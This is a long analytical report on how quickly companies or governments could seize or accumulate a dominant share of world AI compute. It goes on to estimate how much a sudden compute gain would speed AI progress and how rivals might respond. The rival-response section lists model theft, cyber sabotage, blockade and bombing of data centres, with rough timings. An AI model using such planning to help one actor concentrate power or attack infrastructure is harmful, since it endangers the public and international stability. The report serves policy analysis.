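Call the amount of AI compute running today 1. The actor starts with a share *s* of it and redirects a further share *c*. Over some period the world's stock grows to *G* times its present size, so owners install *G* − 1 of new compute. If the actor captures a fraction *f* of that, it gains *f*(*G* − 1). Dividing what it now has by the new world total gives its share:

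share = (*s* + *c* + *f*(*G* − 1)) / *G*

The formula doesn't subtract chips that owners retire. Epoch AI doesn't subtract them from its count of the world's chips either, because AI hardware generally lasts several years and most of it is new. If the stock triples every year, chips more than two years old make up a ninth of it.

Suppose an actor starts with 10% of the world's AI compute, roughly what OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had at the end of 2025, and the total triples in a year. If the actor captures half of the new compute, its share after a year is (0.10 + 0.50 × 2) / 3, or about 37%. If it also redirects 30% of the existing stock at the start, its share is (0.10 + 0.30 + 0.50 × 2) / 3, or about 47%.

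The redirected chips add 30 percentage points to the actor's share of world compute on the first day but only 10 points after one year, because the world total has tripled by then.

### Why the capture rate matters most

The formula can also be turned round to give the growth needed to reach a target share *T*:

*G* = (*f* − *s* − *c*) / (*f* − *T*)

This works when the actor's starting share is below the target and its capture rate is above the target. If the stock triples every year, the time in months is 12 × ln *G* / ln 3. The table applies this to an actor that starts with 10% and redirects nothing.

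| Capture rate | Share after a year | Months to 25% | Months to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 23% | 15 | never |
| 40% | 30% | 8 | never |
| 50% | 37% | 5 | never |
| 60% | 43% | 4 | 18 |
| 80% | 57% | 3 | 9 |
| 100% | 70% | 2 | 6 |

As new chips come to outnumber old ones, the actor's share of total compute approaches the share of new compute it captures. An actor that captures half of new compute therefore approaches half of the total but never reaches it. Even an actor that took every new chip would need six months to go from 10% to half of the total, so reaching half sooner would require taking chips that are already running.

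Redirecting existing compute saves the most time when the capture rate is only a little above the target share. At a capture rate of 60%, redirecting 30% of the existing stock at the start cuts the time to reach half of world compute from 18 months to eight. At 80%, it cuts the time from nine months to three.

Faster growth helps an actor that captures most of the new chips, because everyone else's old chips shrink sooner as a share of the total. If world compute keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, the rate Emberson measured since 2022, an actor that captures 60% of new chips would hold half of world compute in about 16 months. If growth slows to 2.5-fold, it would take 21 months.

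### The wait for new chips

All these times assume that new chips start running as soon as the actor captures them. In practice, they start one or two quarters after the sale. Until then, the chips coming online are from earlier orders, and the actor gets only its old share of them. For an actor that redirects nothing, the delay adds three to six months. The time to half becomes 21 to 24 months at a capture rate of 60%, and 12 to 15 months at 80%. The actor that captured half of new compute would have 27 to 32% after a year rather than 37%.

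The lag adds more than its own length to the timeline if the actor has redirected chips, because those chips' share of the world total shrinks while the actor waits. In the example with 30% redirected and a capture rate of 60%, the time to reach half of world compute rises from eight months to between 14 and 19 months. A government could avoid part of this delay by also taking chips that owners have bought but not yet installed.

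The formula gives the share of world compute an actor controls. Its working share is that figure multiplied by the usable fraction. For a project with a mix of unfamiliar sites, the midpoints estimated earlier for the usable fraction were about 50% one month after access, 70% after six months and 81% after a year. At 81%, an actor that controlled 47% of world compute would have a working share of 38%.

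A low usable fraction also raises the capture rate an actor needs. If only 81% of the compute it captured were usable, an actor that captured 60% of new compute could never have a working share above 49%. An actor that captured 80% would need 15 months instead of nine to reach half, before adding the lag. A company that ordered chips its engineers already knew how to use would lose much less.

### Epoch AI's estimate of a national project

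Berg and Ho estimated for Epoch AI in July 2025 that a US national project could have 27 million H100e, running on 7.4 gigawatts, and finish a training run of 2×10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027. That run would be about 500 times as large as any then known, and 10,000 times as large as the one that produced GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

They made the estimate in two ways. The first starts from a budget of $244 billion a year for three years, the same share of GDP as NASA's budget at its peak. They assumed that 80% would go on hardware and that chips would deliver 30% more computing per dollar each year. The budget would then buy about 17 million H100e, enough for 1.2×10^29 FLOP in 100 days. For the second, they projected Nvidia's sales to American customers and assumed that the project would absorb most of the hardware, which gives the 27 million H100e.

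The size of the run is easy to check. Berg and Ho assumed 100 days of training at 40% of peak speed, using 8-bit arithmetic:

27 million × 1.979×10^15 FLOP per second × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 1.8×10^29 FLOP

This agrees with the 2×10^29 in the article's introduction. The article later gives 3×10^29 for the same stock of chips, which appears to be a mistake. A run of that size would need either about 44 million H100e or more than 160 days.

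The 7.4-gigawatt estimate is probably much too low. Berg and Ho multiplied the power requirement by the same 40% they used for computing speed, but power use doesn't necessarily fall in proportion to speed. A chip can still draw a lot of power while it waits for data, and AI data centres typically draw 60 to 80% of their power capacity. Without the 40% adjustment, the estimate rises to 18.5 gigawatts. The true figure may be even higher, because the largest data centres that Epoch AI tracks support about 1,000 H100e per megawatt. At that rate, 27 million H100e would need about 27 gigawatts before cooling.

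The power requirement matters for a project that would put all its chips in one place, the case Berg and Ho tested. They argued that the 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired power stations already planned for 2027 would be enough, and that the government could concentrate new generation in one region. That argument fails if the project needs 18.5 gigawatts, more than twice the planned capacity. A project that took over existing data centres would have less trouble, because those sites already have electricity.

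Berg and Ho's forecast of the number of chips was too low. The United States will have about 25 to 29 million H100e running at the end of 2026, so the market will have supplied, a year early, the 27 million they forecast for a national project. Much of the difference comes from spending. They expected American AI hardware to cost about $230 billion a year on average, but buyers have spent at least twice that in 2026.

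By the end of 2027, 27 million H100e would be only a little over a quarter of the world's compute. The world's stock will reach about 100 million if it grows 2.6-fold from its present 35 to 40 million. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of very rapid AI progress, also predicted 100 million for December 2027, though it assumed slower growth of 2.25-fold a year. A government that took over every AI chip in the country then would have about 72 million H100e.

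Even so, a single run of 2×10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027 now looks difficult. A 100-day run would have to start by late September, when about 54 million H100e should be running in the United States. If the government took control in early 2027, perhaps 15 to 40% of those chips could work on one pretraining run by then, which would allow a run of 0.6 to 1.5×10^29 FLOP. Berg and Ho warn that developers need time for smaller trial runs before scaling up that much, and more chips would not remove that delay.

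### How much could one company muster?

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) assumes more generally that one company could secure about 10 to 40% of the world's supply of AI chips, or of the power available for AI data centres, for its largest training run. Its central estimate is 26%.

The chip estimate was based on how many chips the largest companies had at the start of 2024. Epoch AI estimated that Google, the largest owner, had between 400,000 and 1.4 million H100e, out of a world total of 1.5 to 3.5 million. It then assumed that a company would use 80% of its compute for training. It reasoned that a company uses about as much compute to run last year's models as it used to train them, and that its training compute quadruples every year, so training uses four times as much compute as inference.

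Later data support the range as an estimate of the share one company might own. By Epoch AI's count, Google had about a quarter of the world's chips at the end of 2025, and the other four leading hyperscalers averaged between 11 and 12% each. But the range is too high as an estimate of the share a company uses for one purpose. OpenAI used only 5 or 6% of running compute for research and training combined at the end of 2025, and no known training run has come close to 26%.

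To get from 10% to the upper end of the range, a company would have to devote nearly all of its parent company's compute to one project, which the 2024 estimate assumed it would do.

### Estimated times for four actors

The table gives this reference's own estimates of how long four actors would take, starting in January 2027. The estimates are rough calculations from the formula, and the inputs are judgements based on the evidence in earlier sections.

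The calculations assume that running compute grows 2.6-fold a year, the rate Li reported in November 2026, and that new chips take three to six months to start work. Both thresholds are shares of running compute. "Never" means that the actor's share would level off below the threshold if the assumed capture rate lasted. "At best" gives the time under the most favourable assumptions, and means that the actor never reaches the threshold under the least favourable ones.

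| Actor and starting share | Conditions | Redirected | Capture rate | Usable fraction | Time to 25% | Time to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer, 15% | ordinary competition | none | 15–30% | 95% | 21 months at best | never |
| Frontier developer, 15% | all-out commercial push | 3% | 25–35% | 95% | 12 months at best | never |
| Frontier developer, 15% | emergency powers | 10–25% | 40–60% | 95%; other owners' chips 50–90% | 2–12 months | 19 months at best |
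| Hyperscaler (Google), 10% | ordinary competition | none | 10–15% | 95% | never | never |
| Hyperscaler (Google), 10% | all-out commercial push | 5–15% | 25–35% | 95% | 8 months at best | never |
| Hyperscaler (Google), 10% | emergency powers | 15–30% | 40–60% | 95%; other owners' chips 50–90% | 2–12 months | 20 months at best |
| US government, near 0% | ordinary competition | none | under 1% | 50–80% | never | never |
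| US government, near 0% | all-out commercial push | 0–5% | 5–15% | 50–80% | never | never |
| US government, near 0% | emergency powers | 35–72% | 35–72% | 50–81% | 3–10 months | 9–12 months at best |
| Chinese government, near 0% | ordinary competition | none | under 1% | 50–80% | never | never |
| Chinese government, near 0% | all-out commercial push | 0–3% | up to 5% | 50–80% | never | never |
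| Chinese government, near 0% | emergency powers | up to 10% | up to 10% | 50–90% | never | never |

For the **frontier developer**, the starting share of 15% is higher than OpenAI's share at the end of 2025. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. At about 1,000 H100e per megawatt, each would have 13 to 17% of the compute running at that time.

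OpenAI's plans suggest that its share will not rise much in 2027. Epoch AI reports an internal forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts that year. If this means 12 gigawatts, and each watt does about 30% more work than a year earlier, OpenAI would capture about 17% of new compute and end the year with 16% of the total. The 30% in the table assumes much faster growth. A developer whose capture rate kept rising might eventually pass half of the world's compute, but this would take more than four years at the pace in Epoch AI's earlier illustration.

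In an all-out push, the developer also rents several running data centres. To get 3% of world compute this way, it would need about four sites the size of Colossus 1, which would cost roughly $40 billion a year at the price Anthropic pays. The assumption that the developer captures 35% of new compute is very optimistic, because even Dylan Patel's bullish forecast implies only about 25% for one developer by late 2027. At 25%, the developer's share of world compute would approach a quarter but never reach it.

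Google is the best-placed hyperscaler because it has the most chips and designs its own. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, by Epoch AI's count, which was about a quarter of the compute sold worldwide that quarter if total sales stayed on trend. But many of these chips are for Anthropic, and Google expects just over half of its 2026 AI compute to go to its cloud business, so DeepMind's capture rate is probably 10 to 15%.

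In an all-out push, Google would keep its TPUs for DeepMind and buy some of Nvidia's output. If it shut down its other products and broke its cloud contracts, it would have a working share of around 20% within weeks. It might briefly reach 25% if its running fleet is at the high end of the estimates, but would then fall below that unless it also got more than a quarter of new chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle would take longer, since each owns at most about half as much compute as Google.

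**Companies backed by emergency powers.** In these rows, the US government orders other owners to rent their chips to the company and gives it first claim on new ones. The two-month figure requires the government to move a quarter of the world's compute in one month and half of that compute to be doing useful work a month later. The twelve-month figure assumes a smaller order and a full six-month wait for new chips. Neither company could reach half of world compute for about 18 months, because most of the gain would have to come from new chips.

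**The US government** would stay well below a quarter of world compute if it paid market prices. Spending the same share of GDP as the Apollo program did at its peak would buy about 13% of the compute added in 2027, if chips deliver 30% more computing per dollar than in 2026. Persuading companies to pool their fleets would work better. The five leading developers together used 38% of the world's running compute at the end of 2025. If they kept that share and put 70% of it into a joint project, the project would have more than 25%. That might take 11 months, with five to negotiate a voluntary agreement and six to combine the fleets.

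With emergency powers, the government could have more than a quarter of world compute in productive use within three months if it seized 40% in the first two and got good help from the owners' engineers. If it seized only 35%, or moved more slowly, it would need closer to ten months. To reach half, it would have to seize nearly every AI chip in the United States, which might take three to six months, and then spend another six months getting 70% of them into productive use. It would also have to seize new chips as they arrived. If the owners resisted, reaching even a quarter could take more than a year.

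**The Chinese government.** If the government took over every chip in China, it would have at most about 10% of world compute, or a working share of 5 to 9%. To pass a quarter, it would have to capture more than a quarter of the world's new compute for several years, which is at least two and a half times the share China has received since 2022.

Growth in world compute affects the estimates that rely on capturing new chips more than those that rely on redirecting existing ones. If world compute only doubled each year, an actor would have to spend almost 40% longer capturing new chips. A frontier developer that captured 30% of new compute would then need more than two years to reach a quarter of the world total. The estimates for the US government under emergency powers would hardly change, because it would get most of its compute from chips that are already running.

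## How much would a sudden gain in compute speed up AI progress?

A project that suddenly had five times as much compute could start training runs of a given size about 13 months earlier than on the current trend. Algorithms also improve every year, so the gain is worth only about seven months of overall progress. The project would get this gain only once, because a project that already has a large share of world compute can't keep growing much faster than the world total. The gain could be larger if AI systems did most AI research, since the same chips would then run AI researchers as well as train models, but how much larger is disputed.

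### How a rising fraction can drive takeoff

Davidson's 2023 *Takeoff speeds report* starts from a simple identity:

compute in the largest training run = world compute × fraction used by that run

The fraction of the world's compute that one developer uses can grow much faster than the total, because the developer can use existing chips, while the total grows only as fast as factories make new ones. A rising fraction could therefore drive takeoff, the period in which AI goes from doing a modest share of the world's cognitive work to nearly all of it, even if nobody made more chips.

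Davidson estimated that one training run could realistically use at most about 10% of the operations that all the world's chips could do in a year. A developer would reach that maximum by using 30% of the chips for four months, which Davidson already thought somewhat aggressive. In July 2022, the largest published training run, for Google's language model PaLM, was 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than that maximum.

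Davidson roughly estimated that the fraction grew tenfold every 18 months between 2012 and 2018. Davidson's central guess for the future was slower growth, tenfold every two years, because spreading one run over many more chips is a hard engineering problem. This guess assumed that governments and companies understood AI's value and were trying hard. Davidson found it conceivable that the fraction could rise a hundredfold in one year, or only tenfold in four.

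The report gives two growth rates for this central guess, about 110% a year in the text and about 75% in the summary, both compounded continuously. At 110% the fraction triples every year, which fits a tenfold rise in about two years. At 75% it roughly doubles every year, and a tenfold rise takes three years. Davidson adds the lower rate to the 22% growth in chip production to get 97% a year for the largest run.

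Takeoff could be extremely fast if developers had plenty of room to scale and used it quickly, and if the capability gap were small. Davidson measures this gap as the increase in effective compute (physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms) needed to go from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. If the gap were a hundredfold or less, one actor could cross most or all of it at once by buying most of a year's chips and making the largest training run 100 times bigger.

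The gap is probably wider than that. Davidson's best guess was 10,000-fold, but he would not have been surprised by 10-fold or 100-million-fold. The evidence was mixed. In Go, four to nine doublings of training compute took AI from intermediate amateur to the world's best player. But extrapolations for language models suggested that they would need at least 10,000 times more compute to master the hardest tests than the easiest. If the gap is 10,000-fold, a hundredfold jump in compute would cover half of it on a logarithmic scale, and better algorithms and more chips would have to cover the rest.

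Davidson also noticed that developers who build very large models early use up the room to scale, which leaves less scope for a sudden jump when AI is more capable. They may also bring the whole takeoff forward, leaving less time to prepare.

### How much room is left

Developers have used much of that room since 2022. About 37 million H100e are running at the end of 2026. At peak 8-bit speed, they could do 2.3×10^30 operations in a year, so Davidson's ceiling is 2.3×10^29. The largest known training run, Grok 4, used 5×10^26.

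Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so the largest training run by now is probably bigger than Grok 4's. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, though it has little data on closed models after early 2025. If Grok 4 was on that trend, the largest run by December 2026 would be about 4×10^27 FLOP.

| | July 2022 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| World compute, operations a year at peak speed | 2×10^28 to 2×10^29 | 2.3×10^30 |
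| Ceiling for one run, at 10% | 2×10^27 to 2×10^28 | 2.3×10^29 |
| Largest known run | 2×10^24 | 5×10^26 |
| Room above the largest known run | 1,000- to 10,000-fold | about 470-fold |
| Room above a run on trend | not applicable | about 60-fold |

The table's 2022 estimates include ordinary graphics chips and, at the upper end, phone processors, while its 2026 figure covers only AI chips. The table also assumes that chips run at full speed. At a third of that speed, the room to scale up training in 2026 shrinks to about 160-fold above Grok 4 and 20-fold above a training run that is on trend. Davidson expected it to fall to between 10- and 100-fold by 2030, and it may already be in that range.

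A project with a quarter of the world's compute would fall well short of the ceiling. After six months, it could probably use 15 to 40% of its chips for one pretraining run. The midpoint of that range is about 7% of the world's compute. Running that share of chips for four months at a third of peak speed would give about 1.8×10^28 FLOP, which is 36 times as much as Grok 4 used but only four or five times as much as a run that kept to the existing trend. The hundredfold jump that Davidson found conceivable in 2023 would be very hard to achieve in 2027.

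### From compute to months

The growth trend gives a simple way to express a gain in compute as time saved. If training compute normally grows *g*-fold a year, a sudden *k*-fold gain saves:

months = 12 × ln *k* / ln *g*

At 4.5-fold growth a year, a fivefold gain saves about 13 months and a tenfold gain about 18. Berg and Ho similarly estimate that if the United States pooled its compute, its largest project would gain four- to fivefold, which would bring scaling forward by about a year even if the country built nothing extra. They estimate that adding spending on the scale of the Apollo program would bring it forward by about two years in total.

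The saving is smaller when measured against all AI progress, because algorithms improve at the same time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls. The estimates range from 1.5-fold a year at small scale to threefold for pretraining alone, and from 3.5-fold to tenfold for all the methods developers use. If algorithms improve three- to tenfold a year, effective compute at the frontier grows 13.5- to 45-fold a year.

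| Sudden gain in compute | Months of growth in training compute | Months of growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5-fold (the five leading developers merged, compared with OpenAI) | 10 | 4–6 |
| 5-fold | 13 | 5–7 |
| 10-fold | 18 | 7–11 |
| 100-fold | 37 | 15–21 |

These months are how much earlier a run of a given size could start. The finished model might not arrive that much sooner, because developers would still need time for smaller trial runs. More chips would let them run several trials at once, but some trials depend on the results of others. Berg and Ho think this may partly explain why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took more time and much more human effort to train than expected. A project that jumped to runs ten times larger would have no experience with the sizes in between.

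### Why the jump happens only once

Frontier training runs have grown faster than world compute because developers have used a rising fraction of it. Runs grow 4.5-fold a year and world compute grows 2.6-fold, so the fraction rises by a factor of about 1.7 a year. A project whose compute suddenly grew fivefold would get about three years of that rise at once, and would then have much less left to gain by increasing its share.

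After the jump, the actor's compute would grow only about as fast as the world's, unless it kept acquiring more than its share of new chips. If algorithms still improved threefold a year, its effective compute would grow 7.8-fold a year instead of 13.5-fold. Developers usually compare capability with compute on a logarithmic scale, and on that scale progress would be about a fifth slower than before.

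Even without an emergency, the leading developers will face the same slowdown when they run out of other firms' compute to absorb. Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to stop then. Even if spending stayed flat, the stock of chips would keep growing for years, each generation would be better than the last, and companies could still do research with the compute they had.

A temporary lead might still matter a great deal. If it let the project build AI that could do most AI research, later progress might depend much less on the growth of world compute.

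### Chips as researchers

A project can use extra chips for training and experiments and, once AI agents can do research, to run more researchers. This is already happening at the leading developers. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cites OpenAI figures showing that the tenth of the company's researchers who use AI most went from using about $1,000 of internal coding agents a day at the beginning of the summer of 2026 to over $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

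The most detailed outside measurement is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining internal test results, training compute, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They tentatively attributed 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI, and were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

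The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) thinks METR gave AI too much credit for the speed-up. Tadepalli points out that a company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas to test has a strong reason to buy more compute for testing them. Counting that compute cuts AI's share of the speed-up from 80% to under half. This estimate rests on an argument about Anthropic's incentives, though it fits with You's finding that the company's spending on compute grew fourfold a year. If Tadepalli is right, extra chips matter more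 than METR's figures suggest.

To represent the trade-off, Tadepalli uses a formula from a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If a project has five times as much research compute but the same researchers, the pace of AI progress roughly doubles, since 5^0.45 is about 2.1. If AI agents do all the research and their number also grows fivefold, the pace goes up fivefold.

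That is the immediate effect, before the easiest discoveries run out. In a standard economic model of research, each doubling of cumulative research effort improves the technology by the same factor. The calculation below uses that model and assumes that research effort normally triples each year, close to the growth in staff and chips that Cunningham and colleagues report.

| After a fivefold gain in research compute | Algorithmic progress in year 1 | In year 2 | Total time gained in the end |
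|---|---|---|---|
| Same researchers, more experiments | 1.5 ordinary years | 1.1 ordinary years | 8 months |
| AI researchers also grow fivefold | 2.2 ordinary years | 1.2 ordinary years | 18 months |

In both cases most of the gain comes in the first year, and progress then returns to its ordinary rate. If training runs were also five times larger and algorithms normally improved threefold a year, the project would end up 11 to 15 months ahead of its old path in effective compute. This estimate excludes any further speed-up from the AI researchers improving at their work.

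Both rows also rest on the generous assumption that five times as many experiments are five times as useful. Researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next, and running a hundred others at the same time doesn't make a three-week experiment finish sooner. Adding chips can shorten some experiments, but only up to a point.

### Do researchers or experiments run short first?

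*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, which measures how far extra labour can make up for a lack of compute. If the elasticity is above 1, researchers can largely replace compute, for instance by choosing their experiments more carefully. If it is below 1, whichever input is scarce limits progress, and at 0, extra researchers achieve nothing without more compute.

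Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As compute became cheaper relative to wages, the companies used much more of it per employee, and Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58 from the size of this shift. They then measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could run. Each experiment has become more expensive because frontier models have grown faster than the price of compute has fallen. On this measure, the elasticity was −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0.

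The second estimate is especially fragile. Whitfill and Wu had little data on research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third as large as training compute. This assumption keeps the number of frontier experiments almost constant, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong. The ratio is also doubtful, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments, which would be nine times as much as went on final training runs.

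The two estimates lead to opposite conclusions about a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster with no new chips. Such an explosion is plausible if labour can replace compute. If it can't, the AI researchers would soon have more ideas than they could test. A sudden gain in chips would then be more valuable, and the project with the most compute would have its greatest advantage, because every developer would be short of chips.

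An actor that suddenly gained compute would have to use it for research to speed up its AI progress. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, the number of near-frontier experiments a project can run depends on its research compute divided by the compute used in the frontier training run. A project that gained five times as much research compute, but also used five times as much compute to train its largest model, could run no more of these experiments than before.

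Some ideas may need large experiments. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), James Tillman and Davidson discuss algorithms that help only at large scale, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the mixture of experts, which uses only part of a model for each piece of text. Researchers who can run only small experiments might test such an idea, see no benefit and drop it. A project with millions of spare chips could try more ideas at full size.

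### Does the gain compound?

Progress compounds if better AI improves AI research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up while human labour and compute stay fixed. It happens when the following product is greater than 1:

return to research effort × gain in effort from more capable AI × gain in capability from better algorithms

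They estimate that the condition holds if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents appeared, the actual gain has been about 9% per point. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and think the gain has been rising.

The strength of the loop is about 0.6 (9 divided by 15). At that strength, progress leads to further progress, but each round is smaller than the last. An initial 10% improvement in algorithms leads to another 6%, then 3.6%, and about 25% in all. At a strength of 0.8, the total would be five times the initial improvement, and at 1 it would grow without limit. A sudden gain in compute would therefore help a project much more if it came when AI was already doing most of the research.

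The acceleration might also be brief. AI tends to help most with problems where it can quickly check whether an answer works, such as making software run faster on a chip. But a program that already uses half of the chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts that fade once AI has solved the easier problems and the harder ones limit further progress.

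*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds an intelligence explosion in 49% of its simulations. An explosion requires AI to become capable of a growing share of research tasks and to do more work per unit of compute on the tasks it can already do. Tadepalli finds that capability is probably improving fast enough, while efficiency is close to the threshold and could fall on either side. A gain in chips resembles a gain in efficiency because it lets a developer run more AI researchers. It doesn't by itself let them take over tasks that still need people, so those tasks would limit the benefit. Tadepalli leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments. If such shortages matter, 49% is too high for a developer that adds no chips.

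Others expect much faster compounding. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, makes a similar extrapolation and stresses that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns. But METR looked only about a year ahead and considered a company whose compute was growing very quickly, so its findings are weak evidence about what would happen after a one-time jump in compute, once growth had slowed.

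Patel argues from mathematics, where AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Progress in mathematics depends partly on new concepts and theories, but an AI developer mostly needs to know which method works, and can find out by testing. Patel therefore thinks persistent AI agents could find a great many improvements by combining known ideas. Patel says the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

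This is a good reason to expect rapid progress on ideas that a few chips can test in an hour. It is less convincing for ideas that need weeks on a large cluster, because persistence doesn't reduce the time or compute those tests take. The value of a sudden gain in compute depends largely on the mix of these two kinds of ideas, and developers have published very little about that mix. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much compute companies use to run AI researchers. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how developers allocate their compute and gave a first snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation.

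## How would rivals respond?

A rival that saw a large project gathering compute would probably start pooling its own within weeks. It might also try to steal the project's models, cut off its materials, sabotage its data centres or negotiate. The benefit of moving first depends on how long the lead would last before one of these responses worked. China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute and could not match an American project's number of chips, so it would have strong reasons to try the other responses.

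### When does moving first pay?

Suppose two equally strong countries must each decide whether to pool their compute now or wait. Pooling takes *m* months. A country that waits and sees the other start needs *r* months to respond, counted from the day the other began. The first mover's lead is then *r* − *m* months, or zero if *r* is less than *m*.

For each month of lead, the leader gains one point and the other country loses one. A country that pools its compute also loses three points, because pooling shuts down useful services, disrupts companies and ends some of the competition between developers. If pooling takes two months and the other country's response takes 12, the lead is 10 months.

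| Lead of 10 months | B pools now | B waits, then answers if necessary |
|---|---|---|
| A pools now | A −3, B −3 | A +7, B −13 |
| A waits, then answers if necessary | A −13, B +7 | A 0, B 0 |

Pooling is A's best choice whatever B does, since 7 is better than 0 and −3 is better than −13. The same is true for B, so this is a prisoner's dilemma: both pool, and both end up worse off than if both had waited.

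Now suppose B can answer in four months instead of 12, which cuts the lead to two months.

| Lead of 2 months | B pools now | B waits, then answers if necessary |
|---|---|---|
| A pools now | A −3, B −3 | A −1, B −5 |
| A waits, then answers if necessary | A −5, B −1 | A 0, B 0 |

A should now wait if B waits and pool if B pools, so A's choice depends on how far it trusts B. If the lead is *L* months and pooling costs *c* points, A should pool when it thinks the probability that B is about to pool is greater than:

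1 − *L*/*c*

With a two-month lead and a loss of three points, that is one in three. Slow pooling has the same effect as a fast response from rivals. If pooling takes 10 months and the response takes 12, the lead is again only two months. If the lead falls to zero, A loses three points and gains nothing.

However, the value of a lead may not grow steadily with its length. If even a short lead let one side build AI that gave it a permanent advantage, both sides would again want to pool whatever the other did. A bonus of 10 points for finishing first is enough to turn the second example back into a prisoner's dilemma. Any delay before B noticed the pooling would also lengthen A's lead.

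Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think the United States and China are closer to the second example. They argue that a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would make war between the great powers or losing control of the AI much more likely. If so, each side should prefer mutual restraint to a race it might win. That preference would lead to restraint only if both governments take those dangers seriously and each believes the other does.

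### The Soviet answer to the atomic bomb

The Soviet atomic bomb programme is the best historical measure of *r*. Soviet spies had reported on British and American work since 1941, and the physicist Igor Kurchatov had run a small laboratory since 1943, but the war left few resources for it. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin ordered an all-out effort under Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Stalin's order, compared with 35 months for the Manhattan Project.

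The Soviet programme took longer even though Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. The historian David Holloway estimates in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that espionage saved one or two years. The Soviets still had to find uranium and build reactors, and their first plutonium production reactor started up only in June 1948.

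The American government expected an even longer lead. As late as July 1949, the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. A government that pooled compute today could also overestimate its lead.

Stalin knew about the Manhattan Project for years before he mobilized against it. A rival may not respond until its leaders are convinced that a technology matters, which can be long after they first hear of the project. Chinese leaders would probably need less convincing, because AI is already in wide use.

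China could also respond faster in some ways, since it already has chips, data centres and skilled developers. But it would need years to match an American project's compute, because it still cannot make enough advanced chips. In November 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent was defending American export controls, so he had a reason to make them sound effective.

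### What a rival could do, and how quickly

The times in this table are rough judgements for a country with China's resources.

| Response | Time to take effect | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pool its own compute | one to three months | it has only about a tenth of the world's compute |
| Steal the models | hours to days once spies have access, which may take months or years to gain | the thief needs chips to run and improve them |
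| Restrict materials | one to three months | chips that already run are unaffected |
| Sabotage by cyberattack | days, after months of preparation | the owners repair the damage |
| Blockade Taiwan | days for new production, months for installed compute | high risk of war |
| Bomb data centres | hours | very high risk of war |
| Negotiate | months to years | each side must trust or check the other |

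Theft could shrink a lead faster than anything except war. A thief could copy a trillion-parameter model in about an hour over an ordinary data-centre connection, though a careful thief would go more slowly to avoid notice. The thief would then have the same model but far fewer chips to run it on, so an American project with several times as much compute could pull ahead again. Stolen research methods might be more valuable than the model in the long run, because the thief could use them to train later models.

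Restrictions on materials can also hurt quickly. On 4 April 2025 China began requiring licences to export seven rare earth elements and the magnets made from them. In May a shortage of magnets forced Ford to close a car factory in Chicago for a week. A similar restriction on chipmaking materials would slow the supply of new chips, as would a blockade of Taiwan. But neither would do much in the first few months to a project that had redirected chips already in American data centres.

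Rival companies have milder versions of the same options. They can bid up the price of chips, hire away staff, complain to regulators, or end a lease at 90 days' notice, as SpaceX could with Anthropic.

### Pooling on both sides in *AI 2027*

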